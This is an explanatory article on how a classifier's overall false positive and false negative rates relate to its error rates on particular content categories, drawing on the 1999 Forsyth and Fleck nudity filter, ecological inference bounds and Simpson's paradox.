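# Does a classifier's overall error rate predict its error rate on particular kinds of content?

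## Error rates, mixed corpora and content categories

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to a class. Spam filters are classifiers, as are programs that screen photographs for nudity or essays for signs that a machine wrote them. Many choose between two labels, "flag" and "do not flag". To find out how often a classifier errs, a tester runs it on a collection of items whose correct labels the tester already knows and counts the mistakes. The collection is often a mixed corpus, which pools different kinds of items, such as landscapes and portraits or news articles and poems. The test produces one or two percentages for the whole collection, and readers tend to apply them to whatever kind of item interests them. Whether this is justified depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how real classifiers behave.

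*Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines most of the terms below. Its definition of a classifier covers only trained models, but the same error rates apply to hand-written rules that sort items.

### A filter and 1,000 photographs

In this invented example, a school district runs a nudity filter on 1,000 photographs. A person has checked every one and judged that 100 show nudity and 900 are harmless. Desserts have their own row because a real test of an image filter in 1999 used albums of dessert photographs.

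| Kind of photograph | Harmless | Harmless but flagged | Nude | Nude but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 400 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Desserts | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Portraits | 300 | 9 | 40 | 2 |
| Beach and pool | 100 | 12 | 60 | 18 |
| All photographs | 900 | 45 | 100 | 20 |

The filter gives each photograph a score, here between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the picture resembles what the filter is meant to catch. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the filter flags every photograph that scores above it. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a Google teaching page, uses the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. Raising a threshold generally produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Every error rate therefore applies to one threshold, and a low rate of false alarms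 quoted by a seller is incomplete without the rate of misses at the same threshold.

A false positive is a harmless photograph that the filter flags, and the district has 45 of them. A false negative is a nude photograph that the filter misses, and there are 20. The filter also flags 80 nude photographs correctly and correctly leaves 855 harmless ones alone. Four figures follow from these counts:

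- False positive rate: the flagged share of the harmless photographs, 45 / 900 = 5%.
- False negative rate: the missed share of the nude photographs, 20 / 100 = 20%.
- Base rate: the share of all photographs that are nude, 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- Precision: the share of flags that are right, 80 / (80 + 45) = 64%.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless photographs that the classifier flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, here 45 of 125, or 36%. A parent who hears "5% false positives" and concludes that a flagged pupil is 95% certain to have stored a nude picture has made this mistake.

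Advertisements often give accuracy instead, which is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly. The district's filter is 93.5% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on the same photographs. Google gives a similar example in which 1% of items are positive, so a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless.

Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the filter does not. Suppose the filter still wrongly flags 5% of the other photographs and misses 20% of the nude ones. If half of the 1,000 photographs are nude, it makes 400 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 94%. If only 10 are nude, it makes 8 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, a precision of roughly 14%. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists who buy AI tools, separate the two kinds of measure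 for this reason. They note that in studies submitted for regulatory approval, about half of the patients commonly have the disease in question, mainly because this keeps the studies small. A hospital where few patients have the disease should expect a lower precision than the study reported.

School monitoring software is a real case in which the conclusions depend on the choice of denominator. For an Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) obtained records from the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, which used a product called Gaggle to scan pupils' accounts. Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, so its precision was a little over one third by their reckoning. Its false positive rate is unknown because a list of alerts leaves out the harmless files that Gaggle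 scanned but did not flag. More than 200 of the false alarms, perhaps a quarter, came from homework, but we can't tell from that count whether homework is unusually prone to false alarms or pupils simply write a great deal of it.

### Kind of content and correct label

The 5% in the invented example is an overall error rate because it covers all 900 harmless photographs. The same division within a single row gives a category error rate. Among harmless photographs, the filter flags 1% of landscapes, 3% of portraits, 12% of beach pictures and 20% of desserts. It misses 5% of the nude portraits and 30% of the nudes in beach and pool pictures.

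A content category is a group of items alike in subject, genre or setting, whatever their correct label. Two beach photographs belong to the same category but may have opposite labels. Pictures of a dessert and a landscape both have the correct label "do not flag", so they are interchangeable in an overall false positive rate even though their subjects differ. A test set can therefore have a correct label for every picture but no record of which ones show food.

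A classifier scores a new photograph using only the pixels and the regularities that its makers wrote into it or that it learned in training. A nudity filter that depends heavily on skin-like colours and smooth curves could give a caramel custard a higher score than a mountain range, although neither contains nudity. ISO/IEC describe a related failure. If every cat picture in a training set is high-resolution and every dog picture is low-resolution, a program may learn to sort by resolution. It would then presumably misclassify a sharp photograph of a dog. The animal's breed, the lighting or the camera can each define a category in this sense if the classifier reacts to it.

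An average accuracy can hide large differences between subclasses. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), a paper on classifiers whose broad classes contain finer ones, includes a worked example of a class made of two equally large subclasses. The proportions in the example correspond to a classifier that is right on 90% of one subclass and 60% of the other. Accuracy on the whole class is then 75%, and four out of five mistakes fall on the weaker subclass.

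The overall rate also depends on the mix, meaning each category's share of the corpus, because it is an average of the category rates weighted by how many relevant items each category contributes. Suppose the district's collection had 200 harmless landscapes and 300 desserts instead of 400 and 100. The filter would flag 2 landscapes, 60 desserts and, as before, 9 portraits and 12 beach pictures. Its overall false positive rate would rise from 5% to 9.2%, even though the base rate would still be 10% and the filter's error rate in each category would be unchanged. Klontzas and colleagues call measures of this type independent of prevalence, their word for the base rate. That is correct as a statement about the formula, but the overall rate can still change when the mix of harmless items changes.

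A test by category, also called subgroup or disaggregated evaluation, reports error rates separately for each kind of content. This takes extra work, because someone has to choose the categories beforehand and sort the items into them. Each percentage is also based on fewer items. The dessert rate above is based on 100 photographs, compared with 900 for the overall rate.

### Three questions in the word "predict"

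Asking whether an overall error rate "predicts" the rate on desserts may mean asking whether the two rates are close. The district knows the overall figure of 5% and would like to expect about 5 flags per 100 harmless dessert pictures. In the invented table, that guess is too low by a factor of four for desserts and too high by a factor of five for landscapes. Because the table is invented, it can't show how much the rates differ in practice, which only tests can establish. How close the rates need to be also depends on the use. A difference between 5% and 7% might not matter to a small photo club, but it would give a service that scans a million harmless pictures 20,000 more false alarms.

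A reader may accept that the classifier makes more errors on desserts than average and still suppose that an overall error rate of 5% puts a ceiling on the dessert rate. A known ceiling would let a buyer plan for the worst case, even if the two rates were far apart.

A district can choose between two filters without knowing any of their error rates exactly, as long as it knows how they rank. If filter A wrongly flags 5% of harmless photographs and filter B 8%, and both miss the same share of nudes, the district wants to know whether A will also wrongly flag fewer photographs of desserts. ISO/IEC similarly distinguish two purposes of a test, "model assessment", which concerns how good a model is and how often it will err, and "model comparison", which concerns the choice between models. They require a comparison to use the same test data for every model, so percentages from two sellers' separate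 tests are not enough to rank the filters, even by overall error rate.

The evidence supports different answers to these questions. An overall error rate can be informative about ranking but misleading about closeness or limits, so people who disagree about its usefulness can both be right. The answers may also differ between false positives and false negatives.

### Who relies on overall figures

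Buyers usually want to know how a classifier will do on their own material, but they rely on its overall error rate, often because they have nothing else. Lurye reports that technology companies closely guard the false-alert rates of school monitoring software, and that the public can see them only where schools keep their own count. Radiologists are in a similar position. Klontzas and colleagues describe a "buyer beware" market in which hospitals have to work out for themselves whether a tool will help. They recommend testing it locally on independent data and looking at clinically meaningful subgroups, which is sound advice, though the customer has to pay for the testing.

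Regulators can treat an overall accuracy figure as deceptive when it comes from only one kind of content. Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate and sold it largely to people who write marketing copy. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, the company claimed this accuracy "across all types of text". The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces the figure to a model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and measured the 98.3% on academic text. On a mix of human and AI-written text from outside academia, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written items. Both results were public. Workado applied one category's accuracy to all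 categories, which is the reverse of applying an average to a single category, but both assume that accuracy is the same across categories. The FTC's final order bars the company from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

Journalists need an error rate they can state in one sentence, and the one readily available comes from the seller. They usually want to know something narrower, such as whether the software flags homework as a threat. Lurye got as far as she did because a public records request produced the actual alerts.

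In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods to the facts of the case, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer. A detector may have an excellent record on a mixed corpus that contains very few documents like the one in dispute. A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same test to machine output offered without an expert, and its draft note suggested that judges consider whether anyone had validated the process in circumstances similar to those of the case. The responsible committee sent the proposal back for revision in June 2026, and the legal news service Law360 describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

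People whom a classifier has flagged need the most specific error rate, the one for content like theirs. In Lawrence, Gaggle deleted pictures from the accounts of students in a photography class as suspected nudity, and the school called the students in. One of them worked out that the flagged image was a portrait of two girls in tank tops, according to a Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The relevant rate for her is how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless student portraits, regardless of how it performs on landscapes.

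Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, sued the university after it found, partly on the basis of detection software, that he had used AI to write an essay. In January 2026 a judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record, the newspaper Newsday reported. Turnitin, which sells detection software, puts its own false positive rate at about 1%. If that holds, 10,000 honest essays will lead to about 100 false accusations if teachers act on every flag, which Turnitin advises against. The overall rate does not show whether those errors are spread evenly across students. Newby has been treated for learning and neurological conditions since he was about two. Summer Chambers, a doctoral student in linguistics, told Newsday that some research suggests the tools may be unfair to people with conditions such as autism,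 though the question needs more study.

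## A 1999 image filter tested on themed photo albums

The desserts in the invented example have a real counterpart. In *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes* (1999), the computer scientists David Forsyth and Margaret Fleck described a program that detects naked people in photographs. They wrote its rules by hand instead of training it on examples. They published its false positive rate for individual photo albums as well as for the whole test, so a reader can see which albums had the most errors and work out much of the reason.

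### Skin first, then limbs

In its first stage the program marks pixels that could be skin. Skin gets its colour from blood, which is red, and melanin, which is yellow to brown, so it has a narrow range of hues and is never very vivid. It is also fairly smooth. The program marks a pixel if its hue and vividness lie within set limits and the texture around it is faint, then fills in small gaps such as highlights. It ignores brightness because pictures from the internet come with all kinds of lighting. As a result it can't distinguish yellow from brown, a side effect Fleck and Forsyth mention in their instructions for rebuilding this stage (*Naked People Skin Filter*). A picture goes on to the second stage only if the marked regions cover at least 30% of it.

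The second stage checks whether the skin-coloured regions contain shapes that fit together like a body. In a photograph, an arm or a thigh looks roughly like a strip with parallel sides, so the program finds pairs of nearly parallel edges, builds strips from them and joins strips of similar width into possible limbs. It then tries to assemble larger structures, such as two thighs and a trunk about twice as wide as either, or two limbs that a pelvis could connect. In the second kind, a single strip can stand in for one limb, because part of an arm or leg may be out of view. The program discards arrangements that a human skeleton doesn't allow and flags the picture if any structure is left.

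### The test and its overall result

Forsyth and Fleck ran the program on 565 target pictures of nudes and 4,289 control pictures without nudes. Choosing controls was difficult because they considered the proper control group for such a program to be "all possible images", so they settled for a large number from many sources. A Californian water agency supplied 1,241 pictures of landscapes, animals and industrial sites. About 2,900 came from the Corel stock photo library, a series of CD-ROMs that each hold 100 pictures on one theme, such as apes or air shows. The other 160 included portraits and snapshots.

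Forsyth and Fleck thought pictures of clothed people would make a poor control set for a nudity filter, since most don't show enough skin to reach the second stage. Their 58 portraits supported this, as only 8 got past the skin test.

| | Nudes (565) | Controls (4,289) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the skin test | 448 (79.3%) | 485 (11.3%) |
| Flagged after both stages | 241 (42.7%) | 182 (4.2%) |

The overall false positive rate was thus 4.2% and the overall false negative rate 57.3%. Forsyth and Fleck had in mind a manager who wants an alarm when nudes keep arriving on an office network. Catching about half of them is enough for that, whereas frequent false alarms would annoy the manager. They fixed the flagging rule before the test, so it was not tuned to the results. A looser rule, which required only a single limb, would have caught 55.9% of the nudes and flagged 6.7% of the controls.

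### Error rates by album

Corel sorts its pictures by theme, so Forsyth and Fleck could count false positives in each album. The errors clustered in certain albums, and they listed the 19 with the highest rates. The counts below are their percentages multiplied by the 20 pictures they took from each of these albums.

| Share flagged | Albums | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Desserts | 12 |
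| 40% | Caverns; Colorado plateau; Cuisine | 24 (8 each) |
| 35% | Barbecue and salads | 7 |
| 25% | Colors of autumn; Fabulous fruit | 10 (5 each) |
| 20% | Copenhagen, Denmark; Decorated pumpkins; Fashion | 12 (4 each) |
| 15% | Acadian Nova Scotia; Antique postcards; Beautiful women; Cowboys; Fire fighting; Flowers close up; Fruits and nuts; Fungi; Images of Egypt | 27 (3 each) |

(The main text of the paper gives the sampling as every fifth picture and the appendix as every tenth. Twenty pictures from a disc of 100 fits every fifth.)

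The program flagged desserts 14 times as often as controls overall. It also flagged them more often than nudes, 60% against 42.7%, though 20 pictures are too few to be sure of that order. The "Beautiful women" album, which most people would probably have expected to produce the most false alarms, was flagged at a quarter of the dessert rate, the same as "Fungi". A tester who listed a few risky categories by common sense might well have left out desserts.

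Readers could not see these differences between albums from the overall figures. *Identifying nude pictures*, a 1996 conference paper by Forsyth and Fleck on the same test, reported the same 4.2% and mentioned that certain foods resemble skin in colour. It has no album table, and the remark about "certain foods" would hardly lead readers to expect a figure as high as 60%.

### Why desserts looked like bodies

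An apple tart is roughly the colour of skin and can easily fill 30% of a photograph. It isn't smooth, but the skin test measures only fine texture. The program shrinks each picture to at most 128 by 192 pixels, then compares each pixel with others a few pixels away, so apple slices more than a few pixels wide register as smooth.

However, the edges between the slices remain, and the second stage builds its strips from edges. Forsyth and Fleck explain that a dessert picture yields so many parallel edges that some combination of them is almost bound to pass for a limb or a pair of hips. The program checks that brightness stays similar along each strip, but it compares only neighbouring steps, so a coarse pattern passes that check too.

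Across all the controls, the second stage corrected many of the first stage's mistakes, rejecting 303 of the 485 pictures that had passed the skin test. It couldn't do the same for desserts because the coarse pattern in a skin-coloured material that got them through the first stage also produced the false limbs. A second check helps much less with a category that tends to pass both checks for the same reason.

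Forsyth and Fleck give a similar explanation for the other albums on the list, which show things with skin-like colours and long, limb-like shapes. Sand and some kinds of rock are similar in colour to skin, which fits the high rates for the caverns and Colorado plateau albums. Forsyth and Fleck expected a more sophisticated second stage to remove these errors.

### Half of the false alarms from a tenth of the pictures

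The 19 listed albums supplied 380 of the 4,289 controls, or about 9%. By the table's percentages they also supplied about 92 of the 182 false positives, slightly more than half. The overall rate of 4.2% is therefore an average of two very different figures:

- In the 19 listed albums, the program flagged 92 of 380 pictures, or about 24%.
- Among all other controls, it flagged 90 of 3,909 pictures, or about 2.3%.

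Someone with a collection of aircraft photographs could reasonably have expected a lower false alarm rate than the published one, and a cookery magazine a much higher one. If the program had flagged all 20 dessert photographs instead of 12, the overall rate would have risen only from 4.2% to 4.4%.

The gap between 24% and 2.3% somewhat overstates the true difference, because Forsyth and Fleck chose the albums for the list by their results. They drew 20 pictures from each of a little over 80 albums, so an album could make the list through an unlucky draw. If every album had a true rate of 4.2%, chance alone would still put about four of them at 15% or higher, so some of the nine albums in the bottom row may be no worse than average. Chance can't explain the results at the top of the table, though. Under the same assumption, we would expect fewer than one album to reach 20%, but ten did. The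 chance that a given album would reach 60% is a few in a trillion.

The 60% is firm evidence about one Corel disc but weaker evidence about dessert photographs in general, because the 20 desserts may share a style of lighting or presentation. Westerveld and de Vries (2003), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Generative Probabilistic Image Retrieval Model on 'Easy' Data*, used Corel albums to test an image search program and warned that pictures within an album are unusually alike, often because the photographer took them in one or a few places. Their program seemed good at finding horses, but they found that it was matching the green grass behind the horses.

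Earlier tests of the program produced different overall false positive rates. In *Finding Naked People*, Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler tested a previous version on 1,401 controls, none from Corel albums, and it flagged 3.4%. A late note in the same paper gives results for an improved version on 2,782 controls, which work out to a false positive rate of about 2%. The 4.2% rate came from the largest and most varied collection. Because both the program and the mix of images changed between tests, we can't tell from these three rates how much of the difference was due to each.

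### What the test could not show about missed nudes

There is no matching table for false negatives, but Forsyth and Fleck did work out why the program missed nudes. It rejected 117 at the skin test, either because the figures were small or because the light had washed out their colour. It missed another 207 at the second stage, often in close-ups without arms or legs and in side views with the arms hanging down. Some kinds of picture were evidently much harder than others, but nobody had sorted the nudes by kind, so a miss rate couldn't be calculated for any of them.

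The targets came mainly from internet newsgroups, in batches of 100 to 150, and Forsyth and Fleck did not record who had posted each picture. In a note they call this "an error in experimental design". One person's postings tend to resemble each other, so that record would have let them sort the targets into groups something like the Corel themes.

The target images also showed mostly white people, with only a small number of Black or Asian people. Forsyth and Fleck believed that the skin test worked equally well for everyone, based on a more varied set of 58 portraits of clothed people. They may be right, but the overall miss rate of 57.3% can't confirm it because it comes mostly from images of white nudes.

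### From single pictures to whole web pages

Forsyth discussed the desserts again at a March 2001 US National Research Council workshop on protecting children from online pornography. In the published talk, *Categorization of Images* (Forsyth, 2002), he said that the program was slightly better at identifying puddings than naked people. He added that a parent or manager who reviews the flagged pictures once a week will soon stop looking if the folder holds 1,500 pictures and all of them are apple pies.

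Forsyth's main worry was about rules that judge a whole page or site by its pictures. At the same workshop, Bilello (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Automatic Web Filtering*, presented a rival filter with a rule of this type. It would download 20 to 35 pictures from a site and classify the site as objectionable if 20–25% of them were objectionable. Bilello put the rule's accuracy at 97%. The rule makes sense if the filter's mistakes are occasional and random, because it will then rarely make several on one site. Forsyth objected that the mistakes aren't random. A filter that gets one picture of a pudding wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, and a site about puddings has many such pictures.

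He called this a "conditional probability issue", meaning that the chance of a second error depends on whether there has already been a first. As a rough estimate from the album table, if one of the 182 falsely flagged controls is picked at random, there is about a 15% chance that the program also flagged another picture picked from the same album. The chance is 4.2% for a control picked at random from the whole collection. The 15% figure assumes that the unlisted controls all share the rate of 2.3%.

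Small differences of this kind add up over a page. Suppose that a filter blocks any page on which it flags at least three of ten pictures, and that the pages in question are all innocent:

| Pictures on the page | False positive rate per picture | Share of such pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture of all controls | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Fungi | 15% | 18% |
| Caverns | 40% | 83% |
| Desserts | 60% | 99% |

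The first row uses the overall error rate and assumes that errors are independent. Under that assumption, the rule would block about 0.7% of innocent pages. But real pages usually keep to one subject. If every innocent page drew its ten pictures from one album, and the albums were as common on the web as in the test, the rule would block nearly 4% of innocent pages, about five times as many. The error rate per picture would be 4.2% in both cases.

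Checking more pictures per page doesn't solve the problem, because it only makes the filter's results more consistent, and its usual result on desserts is wrong. With 30 pictures per page and a limit of nine flags, a filter with independent errors at a rate of 4.2% would block roughly one innocent page in 400,000. The dessert page would be slightly more likely to be blocked than before, with a chance of more than 99.9%.

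### Hand-written rules and learned ones

One hand-written program from the 1990s can't show how much error rates differ between categories in classifiers that learn from examples. Forsyth and Fleck's rules were fixed, whereas a classifier trained on thousands of correctly labelled desserts might have learned to tell pastry from skin. The program does show that the error rate for one category can be many times the overall rate. Its error rate on desserts was high because they shared the properties it used to recognise nudes, and the same can happen with properties that a classifier learns in training.

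Another early nudity filter did learn from examples, and it made different mistakes. Jones and Rehg, in *Statistical Color Models with Application to Skin Detection*, derived their skin colours from nearly a billion labelled pixels, then trained a small neural network to judge pictures by the amount and grouping of skin in them. It caught 85.8% of adult pictures and wrongly flagged 7.5% of 13,970 harmless ones from the web. The most common false positives were close-ups of faces, though Jones and Rehg gave no separate error rate for them. This makes sense for a filter that responds to large connected patches of skin and doesn't check for limbs. The kinds of pictures one filter gets wrong are therefore a poor guide to those another will get wrong.

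They did compare their overall results with Forsyth and Fleck's. At the same false positive rate of 4.2%, their filter caught 75% of adult pictures and the older program caught 42.7%, but they acknowledged that the two tests had used different pictures. Forsyth raised the same problem at the workshop, saying he wasn't sure whether their test had included as many puddings, or as much of the Colorado desert, as his own.

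## What an average error rate permits

Forsyth and Fleck published enough counts to show where their program's false alarms fell, but sellers of classifiers usually give only the overall rate. The overall rate still puts some limits on the rate in a single category, for any classifier and any kind of content.

### Two averages with different weights

Sorting the harmless items into categories changes neither their number nor the number that the classifier flags, so the overall false positive rate splits into one contribution per category:

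overall false positive rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Here f₁ is the false positive rate in the first category and s₁ is that category's share of the harmless items. For the landscapes, desserts, portraits and beach pictures of the invented school district, the sum is:

(400/900 × 1%) + (100/900 × 20%) + (300/900 × 3%) + (100/900 × 12%) = 5%

The overall false negative rate is an average of the same type, but its weights are shares of the items that the filter should flag. For the district's 40 nude portraits and 60 nudes in beach and pool pictures, this gives:

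(40/100 × 5%) + (60/100 × 30%) = 20%

Beach and pool pictures therefore carry 11% of the weight in the first average and 60% in the second, though they make up 16% of the whole collection. A buyer told only that a test set is "16% beach pictures" cannot work out how much those pictures influenced either error rate.

### The highest and lowest possible rate

Suppose a buyer knows the overall rate, e, and the share of the relevant items that belong to one category, s. Call the unknown rate in that category r and the unknown rate on everything else q. The weighted average then has two terms:

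e = s × r + (1 − s) × q, and therefore r = (e − (1 − s) × q) / s

The buyer doesn't know q, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If q is 0, every error falls in the category of interest and r takes its highest value, e/s. If q is 1, the classifier gets everything else wrong and r takes its lowest value. Since r must also lie between 0 and 1, the exact limits are:

- r is at least max(0, (e − (1 − s)) / s)
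- r is at most min(1, e / s)

With Forsyth and Fleck's overall false positive rate of 4.2%, they work out as follows.

| Category's share of harmless items | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 0% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 0% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 0% | 42% |
| 4.2% or less | 0% | 100% |

A category's error rate can be no higher than the overall rate divided by the category's share of the pictures. This limit is useless for small categories. Desserts made up less than 0.5% of the control pictures, so an overall rate of 4.2% was compatible with any dessert rate, including the 60% found from the album counts. The Californian water agency's pictures made up 29% of the controls, so their error rate could be at most 14.7%.

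When errors are common, the lower limit is more informative than the upper limit. The same program missed 57.3% of nudes. If half the nudes in such a test were outdoors, the program must have missed at least 14.6% of the outdoor ones, and it could have missed them all.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, derived the same ceiling while studying how to train models that do well on the part of their data they handle worst. For a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same item, the error rate on the worst tenth of the test items is exactly min(1, e/0.1), so a classifier with 90% accuracy is wrong on its entire worst tenth. Anyone can form such a group after the test by collecting the classifier's mistakes, which need not have anything else in common. Some set of items therefore always reaches the ceiling. Whether a recognisable kind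 of content, such as desserts, comes close to it depends on the classifier.

Zhai and colleagues' formula also gives a modest reason to prefer a lower overall error rate. Halving the overall rate from 4.2% to 2.1% halves the highest possible error rate on any tenth of the corpus, from 42% to 21%.

### Turnout, vaccination and other group rates

Social scientists have long faced this problem. Election returns show how many people voted in a precinct and the census shows how many of its adults are Hispanic, but neither shows how many Hispanic adults voted. Working out group rates from such totals is called ecological inference. In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King credits Duncan and Davis (1953) with the method of bounds, which finds the lowest and highest group rates consistent with the totals.

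King gives the example of a Pennsylvania precinct where 88% of the voting-age population was Hispanic and turnout was 19%. He puts Hispanic turnout between 7% and 21% (the rounded inputs give 8% and 22%), but turnout among everyone else could have been anything from 0% to 100%. The two rates are linked, because each extra percentage point of Hispanic turnout would mean turnout about seven points lower among everyone else. A classifier's error rates on different categories are linked in the same way. A category with a tenth of the harmless items can have the maximum false positive rate of 42% only if the classifier makes no false positives on the other nine tenths.

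King also points out that researchers get narrower limits for a whole district if they calculate them precinct by precinct and then average them. A buyer can do the same when a seller breaks down the results by source, even if the sources don't match the categories of interest. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 harmless photographs, 100 of them of food, and wrongly flags 42. From the total alone, the false positive rate on food photographs could be as high as 42%. But if all 42 came from one website, and only 10 of the food photographs came from there, that rate can be at most 10%.

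*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's limits as sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or an assumption, and says the resulting range is often wide. Several methods give a single number instead, but each requires a strong assumption. The "neighbourhood model", for example, assumes that all groups within a neighbourhood have the same average outcome. A reader who sees an overall false positive rate of 4.2% and expects 4.2% on desserts makes the same assumption about the kinds of content in a test corpus.

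Another method, ecological regression, compares places where the groups have different shares. For a classifier, this would mean comparing corpora with different mixes of content. If the overall false positive rate is 4% on a corpus where a tenth of the harmless pictures show food, and 8% on one where three tenths do, the only pair of rates that fits both results is 22% for food and 2% for everything else. This calculation assumes that food pictures are equally hard in both corpora, and that the other pictures are too, so it gives the wrong rates if, for example, more of the food pictures in the second corpus are close-ups of custard.

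Elzayn and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, about the direction of a difference but not its size. They applied it to Covid-19 vaccination in US counties, assuming that local conditions widen whatever gap already exists between Democrats and Republicans in the same county. About a million individual health records supported this. They concluded that 61–81% of Democrats and 33–56% of Republicans were vaccinated, and their range for the gap between the parties was about 67% narrower than the method of bounds gives. A buyer could reason similarly about a nudity filter. If food is at least as hard for the filter as other content, the false positive rate on food can't be below the overall rate. If food makes up a tenth of the corpus and the overall rate is 4.2%, the possible range shrinks from 0–42% to 4.2–42%, which is still very wide. The buyer also needs a reason to believe that food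 is at least as hard as other content.

Such assumptions can work well in practice. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, collected 459 datasets for which the true group rates were known. On those that met their conditions, a method that assumes a simple relationship between a group's behaviour and its share of the local population narrowed the ranges by about 45% on average, and the ranges still contained the true value more than 97% of the time. But these were data about people, mostly from censuses and similar sources, and errors on photographs or essays may not follow equally regular patterns.

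### When the overall rate is a good guide

An overall error rate applies to every category if, among items with the same correct label, errors are unrelated to category. Suppose someone divides the district's photographs by whether the file name starts with a letter from A to M. The filter looks only at pixels, and the names presumably have no connection with what the pictures show, so both groups should have a false positive rate close to 5%. If one group happened to contain more nudes, the filter would flag more pictures there, but the error rates would not change.

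Fairness researchers call a version of this condition separation. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined whether the best possible model would satisfy separation under each of six ways in which groups can differ. The model was guaranteed to satisfy it in only one case. In that case, the groups had different base rates, but items with the same correct label looked alike across groups, and the model did not know which group an item came from.

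Content categories seldom fit that description. Desserts and landscapes, for example, are separate categories because they look different. A filter may still have similar error rates on both if it ignores the features that distinguish them, but a buyer can't tell from the overall rate whether it does.

The overall rate is also informative about a category that makes up most of the corpus, though it sets an upper limit more than it provides an estimate. If the category's share is 90%, its error rate can't exceed 4.7% but could be zero, because all the errors could fall in the other tenth of the corpus. The lower limit rises above zero only when the share passes 95.8%.

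Finally, if the overall rate is low enough, dividing it by a small share still gives a low ceiling. With an overall false positive rate of 0.01%, the ceiling is 0.1% for a kind of content that makes up a tenth of the harmless items and 1% for one that makes up a hundredth. Even with no false positives, a tester needs about 30,000 randomly chosen harmless items to be 95% confident that the true overall rate is below 0.01%.

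### The same classifier on a new mix

The invented district's overall false positive rate rose from 5% to 9.2% when its collection held more desserts. Changing the mix of categories can move the overall error rate anywhere between the lowest and highest category rates, but not outside that range. The 19 worst albums had a false positive rate of about 24% and supplied 9% of Forsyth and Fleck's controls. If they had supplied half, the overall rate would have been about 13% instead of 4.2%.

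This makes trends in the overall rate hard to interpret. If a photo-sharing service sees its overall false positive rate rise from 4% to 6%, its classifier may have got worse, or its users may have started to post more pictures of food. The service can tell which happened only if it has error rates by category. It can also use those rates, and each category's share of its own collection, to predict its overall rate on a new mix of pictures, as long as the category rates stay the same.

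Pfohl and colleagues propose a related way to investigate a gap in a model's performance between one group and the whole population. They reweight the population to match the group on some factor, such as the characteristics the model uses, and recalculate performance. If the gap disappears, that factor accounts for it. They tested this on US census data with models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in people's characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method doesn't show whether a performance gap comes from poor training or would remain even with the best model.

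### How two classifiers can swap places

Suppose that two sellers each test their own filter on 1,000 harmless photographs, with different mixes:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate on landscapes | 1% | 2% |
| False positive rate on food | 20% | 30% |
| Landscapes in the seller's test | 500 | 900 |
| Food pictures in the seller's test | 500 | 100 |
| Overall false positive rate | 10.5% | 4.8% |

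Filter A is better on both landscapes and food, but its advertised false positive rate is more than twice the other filter's because its seller tested it on more food pictures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

*Simpson's Paradox* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reproduces the example that gave the paradox its name. Half of the patients given a medical treatment recovered, and so did half of the untreated ones, which suggests that the treatment did nothing. But treated men did better than untreated men (61% against 57%), and treated women did better than untreated women (44% against 40%). The overall rates were equal because women recovered less often than men and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. Similarly, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a higher share of patients died in Italy than in China, although within every age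 group the share was higher in China.

This kind of reversal can't happen if both filters process the same items. Each category then has the same share, s, for both filters, and the difference between their overall rates is:

s₁ × (a₁ − b₁) + s₂ × (a₂ − b₂) + …

where a and b are the category rates of filters A and B. If A has the lower rate in every category, every bracket is negative and so is the total. On 500 landscapes and 500 food pictures, A's overall rate is 10.5% and B's is 16%. On 900 and 100, the figures are 2.9% and 4.8%. The two filters don't need identical photographs for this, since equal shares of each category are enough if the category rates hold steady.

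Comparing averages from separate tests is also safe if A's error rate on its worst category is lower than B's on its best, because A's average will then be lower whatever the mix of categories. In simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, reversals occurred in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. This is somewhat reassuring, but sellers don't pick their test material at random. A reversal could also have occurred in Jones and Rehg's comparison of their filter with Forsyth and Fleck's, because the two filters were tested on different pictures.

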